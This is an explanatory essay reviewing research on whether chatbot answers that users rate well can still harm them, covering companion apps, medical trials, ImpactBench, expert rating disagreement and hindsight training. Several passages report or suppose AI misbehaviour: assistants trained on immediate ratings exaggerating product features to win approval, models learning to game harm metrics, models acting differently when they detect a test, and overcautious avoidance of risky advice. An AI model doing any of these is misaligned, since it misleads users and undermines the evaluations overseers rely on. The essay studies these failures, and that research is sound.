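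The largest randomised trial on the subject only partly answers whether well-rated answers can leave users worse off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

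The assigned type of chatbot or conversation made no clear difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but this is a correlation even though the trial was randomised, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how the same people would have felt without one. Participants who trusted the chatbot more also tended to depend on it more, though again the link may not be causal. Trust is the trial's closest measure to a rating, and it was measured in the same people as the outcomes.

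In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. The paper has since appeared in Nature Human Behaviour (Stanford University, 2026). Participants reported how intensively they used the service, how much they disclosed to their chatbots, and their life satisfaction, mood, loneliness and sense of belonging. The researchers also analysed 4,664 chat sessions that 237 participants had shared.

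About 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51% described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner". Overall, people who used it more intensively had higher wellbeing. But among people who used it equally intensively, those who came mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than others.

The two patterns interact. Among people with other main reasons, wellbeing rose by 0.30 for each step up in intensity. For companionship users, the paper's estimates give

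0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01.

Heavier use therefore had essentially no relationship with wellbeing in this group. Among everyone else, heavier use went with higher wellbeing, so the gap between the groups widens as use increases. High engagement would be a mildly encouraging sign for most users, but the company could learn nothing from it about the wellbeing of those who rely on the chatbot for companionship.

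Disclosure looks worse by the same calculation (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Companionship users who confided more had clearly lower wellbeing, and some of them wrote about suicidal thoughts or childhood trauma. But when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship users by how they described their chatbots, rather than by their main reason for using them, the extra effect of disclosure was small and could have been due to chance.

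People took the survey only once, so it can't separate cause from effect. Someone in distress has more to confide and more reason to look for company, whether or not the chatbot helps. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, told Stanford that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but the survey can't show that AI caused the loneliness.

Studies that follow people over time give better evidence of whether chatbots leave users worse off. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so may have made them lonelier later. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Reddit posts of people who had started using AI companions with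 those of similar people who hadn't. The companion users began to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but they also expressed their feelings more and wrote more about other people.

These studies make it more plausible that AI companions harm some of their users. But a divorce, for example, could lead someone both to download a companion app and to become lonelier over the following months. A trial that randomly gave some people a companion and others nothing, then asked both groups about their lives a year later, would be much more convincing.

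### When assistants help

Other trials have found large benefits. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked through written cases, half of them with a language model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For a case of a rare blood vessel disease, the rates were 85% and 0%.

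This result probably differs from that of Bean's trial partly because the users were medical students, who know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of possible diagnoses. But they had the model with them during the test, so their scores, like the practice scores in the Turkish school, show that they did better with help and don't show whether they learned anything.

There is also some evidence of learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people worked on maths problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those without help improved by about 2%. Help from human tutors produced gains similar to those from ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT wrote its help in advance, so participants could not ask it for the next answer.

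The largest medical trial found neither clear harm nor clear benefit to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers, who treat patients there but aren't doctors, to use a language model that commented on their notes as they worked, and another 51 to work without it.

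Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better when the officer had the model, with the odds of a good rating about 1.7 times as high. In a survey of 826 patients, both groups were equally satisfied. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the model and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, treatment failure was estimated to be slightly less likely with the model, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

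In this trial, expert ratings clearly improved, but any improvement in patients' health was too small to detect. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the better ratings could still reflect a modest benefit. The ratings and health outcomes came from the same set of visits, although the experts reviewed only about a fifth of them.

The effect may have been weak partly because clinicians often ignored good advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of the model's most serious warnings to be wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, and the experts thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. As in the British trial, the result depended only partly on the quality of the advice.

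### How common is the split?

Nobody has yet collected ratings for a random sample of conversations and followed up with the users, so any estimate of how often well-rated answers leave users worse off is rough. Counting studies wouldn't help, because researchers tend to look for cases where they already suspect that good ratings go with bad outcomes.

In Anthropic's data, the clearest sign that good ratings can accompany harm is that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. These conversations made up 0.048% of the sample, or about one in 2,100. A broader count would include every conversation with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues describe about 28,000 of these across their three categories. If that figure covers their whole sample, the share is at most 1.9%, and less if some conversations belong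 to more than one category.

That suggests that users' approval and their interests visibly diverge in one in 2,000 to one in 50 conversations with Claude. The lower figure is probably too low, because most harm happens after the conversation ends. The higher figure is probably too high for the kinds of harm the study covers, since many of the flagged conversations did no damage, and an above-average share of thumbs-up doesn't mean that every user was pleased. Neither figure includes lost learning, because a conversation in which a student copies an answer looks like any other with a satisfied user.

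How often well-rated answers leave users worse off also depends heavily on what people ask. This is less likely when people can check an answer at once, for example by running a program. It is more likely when the answer they enjoy differs from the one that would help them and they won't find out for a while, as with disputes with friends, homework and loneliness. The same is true of a burn if the assistant recommends ice, which can soothe the pain but damage the skin further.

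If ratings favoured the worse answer in only 2% of conversations, they would be a very good guide to which of two assistants is better overall. Training an assistant on them could still be dangerous, because it can learn to recognise those conversations, as the model did in the simulations by Williams's team.

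## Ways of measuring harm directly

Safety tests can make up for a helpfulness score that doesn't register harm, but only if they cover the harms that the score leaves out. Where they do, developers can argue that the score's gaps don't matter, because an assistant also has to pass the safety tests before release.

### What safety tests cover

Standard safety tests mostly concern requests that an assistant should refuse. Testers send prompts such as a request for help with fraud and count how often the assistant responds harmlessly. They also send innocent prompts that sound risky and count how often the assistant refuses them. Anthropic reports both rates for Claude Opus 5, along with tests of longer conversations. For the main score in OpenAI's tests of disallowed content, "not_unsafe", a grading model checks that an answer contains nothing the company's policies forbid.

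These tests are good at catching misuse and plainly dangerous output, but much of the harm in trials of assistants came from ordinary answers that people liked. An assistant that confidently tells someone to ice a burn passes, because it hasn't refused an innocent request and has probably broken no rule. An assistant that writes a student's essay or takes the user's side in a quarrel would pass for the same reasons.

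Laboratories have begun to test for some of these harms. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced two tests, one for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and one for mental health emergencies such as delusions or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to update its default model, and that the update led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The Decoder reports that compliance with OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis, from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. In November 2025, with GPT-5.1, OpenAI made both tests part of its standard review before a launch.

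The 2026 system cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models, go somewhat further. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use, including severe cases where the danger comes from the context rather than the explicit request. On user wellbeing, Anthropic concentrates on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm.

These tests do find problems. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on its own site, claude.ai. That change wouldn't automatically protect someone using the same model through another company's app. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Counting both is useful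 because a developer who measured only sycophancy could reduce it by making the assistant unpleasant. Progress isn't steady, either. On Anthropic's standard safety tests, which include user wellbeing, the company describes Mythos 5.1's results as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5.

All these tests grade what the assistant writes. The emotional reliance test checks whether an answer breaks a policy about attachment, but it doesn't measure whether users become attached. A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

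Academic research has concentrated on measuring things other than harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of the ethical qualities of AI systems from 257 papers, nearly all published by 2023. About 90% of the measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The remaining 79 cover seven other principles, including avoiding harm, doing good and respecting people's autonomy.

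Most of the measures assess a model or its output. Only 201, a quarter of the total, assess what happens between the output and the user, and 81 of those are about trust, which can be high even when the advice is bad. Rismani and colleagues also found little guidance on the score at which a developer should change or withdraw a system. Their review predates most research on chatbots, so these proportions may have changed.

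*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mainly by Google employees, comes much closer to measuring harm. Assessors judge the safety of a health answer by how a person might come to harm through understanding it in a certain way, acting on it or failing to act. They consider how severe and how likely the harm is, even if the answer is accurate. They would mark down advice to ice a burn, and also a correct answer so alarming that it causes needless anxiety. But they would still have to predict what the reader does.

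### ImpactBench

Search engineers can penalise harmful pages with compatibility or NDCGf once somebody has labelled the pages. With an assistant, a tester has to define harmful behaviour in advance and then look for it in new answers. The broadest attempt so far is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026). It works in four steps:

1. A language model drafted metrics from 26 benchmarks, some already published and some submitted by experts, and the project's own experts reviewed them. This produced 809 metrics, each naming one behaviour. Of these, 460 describe something desirable, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe something undesirable, such as encouraging excessive engagement.
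2. Another model wrote three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version, for a total of 4,854.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in every scenario with each of ten assistants, for up to six turns. This produced 48,540 conversations. The simulated user had instructions to push for a failure, for example by mentioning a deadline or rejecting the first answer.
4. GPT-5.6 Luna read each conversation and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. An assistant passed if it showed a desirable behaviour or avoided an undesirable one.

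The assistants showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. This doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder than helping, because the two sets of metrics test different things. The gap between the best and worst assistants is more informative. It was 15.9 points for desirable behaviour and 38.6 points for avoiding undesirable behaviour. The table shows five of the ten assistants.

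| Assistant | Showed desirable behaviour | Avoided undesirable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% |

Grok and Gemini are only 2 points apart on desirable behaviour but more than 14 points apart on avoiding undesirable behaviour. Someone choosing between them on the first score alone would miss most of the difference. The two scores rank the ten assistants in nearly the same order, though (a rank correlation of 0.94), so the desirable-behaviour score is a good guide to which assistants behave better, but not to how much better. It might be a better guide than users' ratings, since experts chose what to count as desirable.

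The assistants did worst on learning. They showed desirable behaviour in 45.9% of these tests and avoided undesirable behaviour in only 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline got Claude Sonnet 5 to write a thesis statement, an outline and then the whole essay. The assistant kept to a rule about academic honesty by later refusing to make up citations, but it had already done the work the student was supposed to learn from.

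Scores for physical health are similarly split, with 72.9% for desirable behaviour and 34.9% for avoiding undesirable behaviour. Assistants usually failed by giving a diagnosis or recommending medication without a clinician. Someone who can't see a doctor might reasonably prefer an assistant that does these things.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked the scores by having Luna judge 240 conversations three times each. It gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. A panel of 19 outside experts also reviewed a sample. For four metrics, several experts judged the same conversations, and Luna agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. The experts agreed with one another less often, between 44% and 73% of the time depending on the metric. When asked whether the conversations really tested the metric, the experts answered yes in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and answered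 no in three.

Sonnet 5 and Luna were among the assistants, but Sonnet 5 also played the users and Luna was also the judge. Sonnet 5 came third on desirable behaviour and Luna came second, and their additional roles may have favoured them.

None of these figures is a rate of harm. For one kind of situation, the share of conversations that harm a user is

(how often the situation arises) × (how often the assistant fails in it) × (how often a failure leaves the user worse off).

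ImpactBench estimates only how often the assistant fails when the relevant situation arises, and it does so under pressure that most users don't apply. Suppose the situation arises in 1% of conversations, the assistant fails in 47% of those, and one failure in 20 hurts someone. Then about one conversation in 4,300 does harm. If only one failure in 500 hurts someone, the rate is about one in 100,000, but the ImpactBench score is the same.

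A simulated user can't show whether a real person's injury healed or how a student did on an exam. Evidence of those outcomes has to come from studies of people, and the Turkish school trial provides some for learning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ask anyone who submits a metric to justify it with evidence or established expert knowledge, but they describe their own measures as "behavioral proxies". Six-turn conversations are also too short to show someone becoming dependent over several months.

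### What averaging the experts conceals

If behaviour is only a proxy, a developer might ask specialists to judge the likely harm. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works for mental health. Four models answered 90 invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. Three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and practising. They then rated all 360 answers on eight five-point scales, including the severity and likelihood of harm.

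Jafari and colleagues found that the raters agreed poorly. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. For all the scales pooled, it was 0.27, so nearly three-quarters of the variation came from the raters or from error.

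The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD. Individual ratings typically lay only about half a point from the average of the three. Some of the low agreement may also come from how agreement is calculated, because raters have few real differences to agree on if most answers are of similar quality.

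But much of the disagreement was consistent, which matters more for anyone who plans to average the ratings. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries, meaning how clearly the assistant sets out its limits. This psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A second was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested getting help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the second rated 4.

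If one psychiatrist rates an answer 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, the same as for an answer that both consider mediocre and rate 3. A reward model trained on the averages would treat the two answers as equal, even though one psychiatrist thinks the first is good and the other thinks it is inadequate. More raters would make the average more precise but would not remove this problem.

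In interviews, the third psychiatrist explained that a safe reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. So the three were partly predicting different harms. One worried about answers that hurt people directly, one about answers that put people off seeking help, and one about answers that ignore a person's culture and circumstances. Any of them could be right about a particular patient, but they couldn't find out from a single written answer. One psychiatrist said that "you're doing fine" might feel supportive and still delay treatment for years.

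Jafari and colleagues recommend recording each expert's approach next to the rating, and having a person review the most disputed cases instead of averaging the ratings. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession, and each rated every answer only once, so the study can't show how consistently each psychiatrist would rate the same answer. Still, it is good evidence that expert labels can hide disagreement about what counts as harm.

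### Asking users later

The alternative is to wait and ask the people affected. Feeds already do some of this by adding predicted survey answers to the ranking score as a weighted term. But one platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in the actual answers (0.2 squared).

Surveys are more reliable for comparing whole rankings, because nobody has to predict an individual's answer. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison without the platforms' help in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension applied the alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One added news from reliable sources. Another moved constructive posts up and toxic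 ones down. Participants answered long surveys at the start, before the election and before the inauguration, and the extension put one question into their feeds each week.

| Outcome | Average effect of the alternative feeds |
|---|---|
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Reported quality of experiences on social media | −0.038 standard deviations |
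| Wellbeing | No detectable effect |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The effects are tiny, but they point in different directions, which is the best argument for measuring outcomes separately. A platform that tracked only political hostility would consider the new feeds a success, as would one that tracked only time spent on X. But users reported slightly worse experiences.

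The drop in reported experience came mostly from two of the five feeds, the one that added news and the one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a clear drop in reported experience. A designer may therefore be able to reduce hostility without making users' experience worse, but would need to measure both to know.

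The lack of an effect on wellbeing is hard to interpret. The extension worked only on computers, and people mostly use social media on their phones, so participants probably still saw plenty of their normal feeds. Responses also fell by 78%, from 16,823 on the first survey to 3,739 on the last. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the people who stopped responding differed from those who stayed, but they could compare the two groups only on the data they had recorded.

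An assistant's developer could run the same kind of trial by asking users, a few days after a conversation, whether they followed the advice, whether they regret it, and whether the problem is any better. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily took personal advice from assistants but that their wellbeing didn't improve. Ratings collected on the day of the conversation would have missed this result.

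The number of users a developer needs to survey depends on how small an effect it wants to find. Suppose 10% of users regret following the current assistant's advice and a new version lowers this to 9%. The developer needs about 13,500 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 22% of people reply, it has to contact about 61,000 users of each version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do this every month, but a small developer or an outside researcher would struggle.

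Asking users later whether they regret following advice still misses harm that they don't connect with it. If the developer puts the question to randomly chosen users of two versions, it can at least compare how long their burns took to heal, even if nobody knows the cause. The developer would need a long A/B test to find harm that builds up over a year.

### Training on hindsight

Training uses many thousands of ratings, so waiting a week for each one is too slow. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the wait. Its main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution and chooses among three whose features only the assistant can see.

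In ordinary training, the customer rates the assistant at the end of the chat. The rating then depends on how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating. With hindsight training, a language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, and gives its rating only after learning whether the product meets the requirement. The assistant no longer gains by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution, because the customer will have found out by then.

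This works even if the simulation is imperfect, as long as the outcome the rater sees doesn't depend on the assistant's claims about it. Errors in the simulation may make the ratings less accurate, but they give the assistant no new reason to mislead.

Liang and colleagues define how well the customer did with a simple rule:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement
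- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying something that does.

A customer who pays $500 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $400 scores 0.8. During training on immediate ratings, simulated customers' satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. When training used hindsight ratings instead, both satisfaction and the score rose.

The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama 3, a small open model, on 200 people recruited online. Participants rated the assistant after the chat and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and a return counted as regret.

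| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

This is unusually clear evidence that well-rated answers can harm users, because the same people gave the ratings and experienced the outcomes. A developer relying on the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the assistants. Buying nothing scores 0, so customers of the first assistant, who averaged −0.16, did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The loss was hypothetical, though, since nobody received a real television.

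The second assistant also barely lost anything on the immediate rating. In this setting, training on outcomes cost almost nothing in user satisfaction.

Shopping is an easy case because each product either meets the requirement or doesn't, and the researchers had the full list of features. Rating advice to ice a burn depends on correctly simulating what ice does to it. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the arm heals well, the bad advice will get a high hindsight rating. Advice about leaving a job is harder to rate, since the simulator would have to generate several years of someone's life. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated outcome isn't enough for long and complicated chains of events.

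Users who judge advice in hindsight also don't see what would have happened with different advice. A customer can judge a purchase without that comparison, just by learning whether the television is suitable. But someone whose burn took three weeks to heal can't tell from that alone that it would have healed in two with cool water.

### Who decides, and at what cost

Every method here requires someone to decide what counts as harm. Stray's team treated hostility between parties as a problem, but some participants may have preferred their old feeds, even with the hostility. The psychiatrists couldn't agree on whether an assistant must keep saying that it is an AI. ImpactBench lets outside experts and communities propose metrics, which brings in a wider range of values but doesn't settle conflicts between them.

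This objection is fair when applied to a single harm score presented as neutral. It is weaker against measuring harm at all, because leaving harm out is also a decision about values. A metric that gives both dangerous and useless advice a zero treats them as equally bad. Developers could publish separate results for learning, dependence, regret and so on, and let people weigh them differently. ImpactBench does this on its website, although it also combines the results into an overall grade.

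Another worry is paternalism, since a company that knows which answers are good for people might start giving them those answers whether they want them or not. Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent who doesn't give in to every request for sweets. Critics would find this comparison alarming, since most users are adults and never chose the company as a parent. But the wellbeing mode that Anderson and colleagues propose is milder than the comparison suggests, since it is optional and the assistant would have to justify any disagreement. They also warn that heavy-handed guidance can provoke people into resisting it.

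Making the mode optional answers most of the objection but limits the benefit, so the default would still matter most. Fewer than 1% of Meta's users turned on an option to hide like counts, and the people most attached to a flattering assistant are probably the least likely to ask for a blunter one.

Measurement alone is not paternalistic. A company that finds that 64% of customers regret their purchases hasn't restricted anyone's choices. It could respond by telling customers about the problem, correcting false claims or doing nothing. The shopping assistant served its customers better mainly by telling them the truth, which few people would call an imposition.

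Privacy is harder to protect, because the most useful outcomes to measure involve people's medical records, bank accounts and family life. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would like monitoring of health assistants to eventually cover people's health, but note that separate organisations hold the relevant data and that sharing them raises privacy problems. Asking people a voluntary question a week later is much less intrusive than linking to their medical records, but it produces weaker evidence, because those who answer may not be typical and can report only what they know.

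Direct measurement is also expensive. Jafari's team needed 8,640 ratings from psychiatrists to cover 360 answers. ImpactBench avoids most of that expense by using models at nearly every step, but as a result it doesn't observe real users. A developer could run the cheap tests on every version and save follow-up surveys for major releases, when a mistake would affect the most people.

Finally, a harm score can become a target like any other. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers train on failures on measures such as autonomy and dependence. In one of their examples, a learner asks the assistant to choose between two courses, and the judge checks whether the assistant invites the learner to weigh the options. An assistant trained on that metric could learn to add "What matters most to you?" and then choose anyway. It might pass more often without making learners better able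 to decide. The theorem about incomplete proxies also applies to 809 metrics if they leave out something that competes with what they include.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier Anthropic models did. Keeping some scenarios secret would make it harder to train models for the test, but a model could still detect that a conversation is artificial.

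Real outcomes are harder to fake. An assistant can learn to sound as though it supports a student's learning, but that won't by itself raise the student's score on an exam taken without it. Even so, a company that trained an assistant to reduce users' regret could end up with one that avoids any advice a person might later regret, including advice to take a worthwhile risk.
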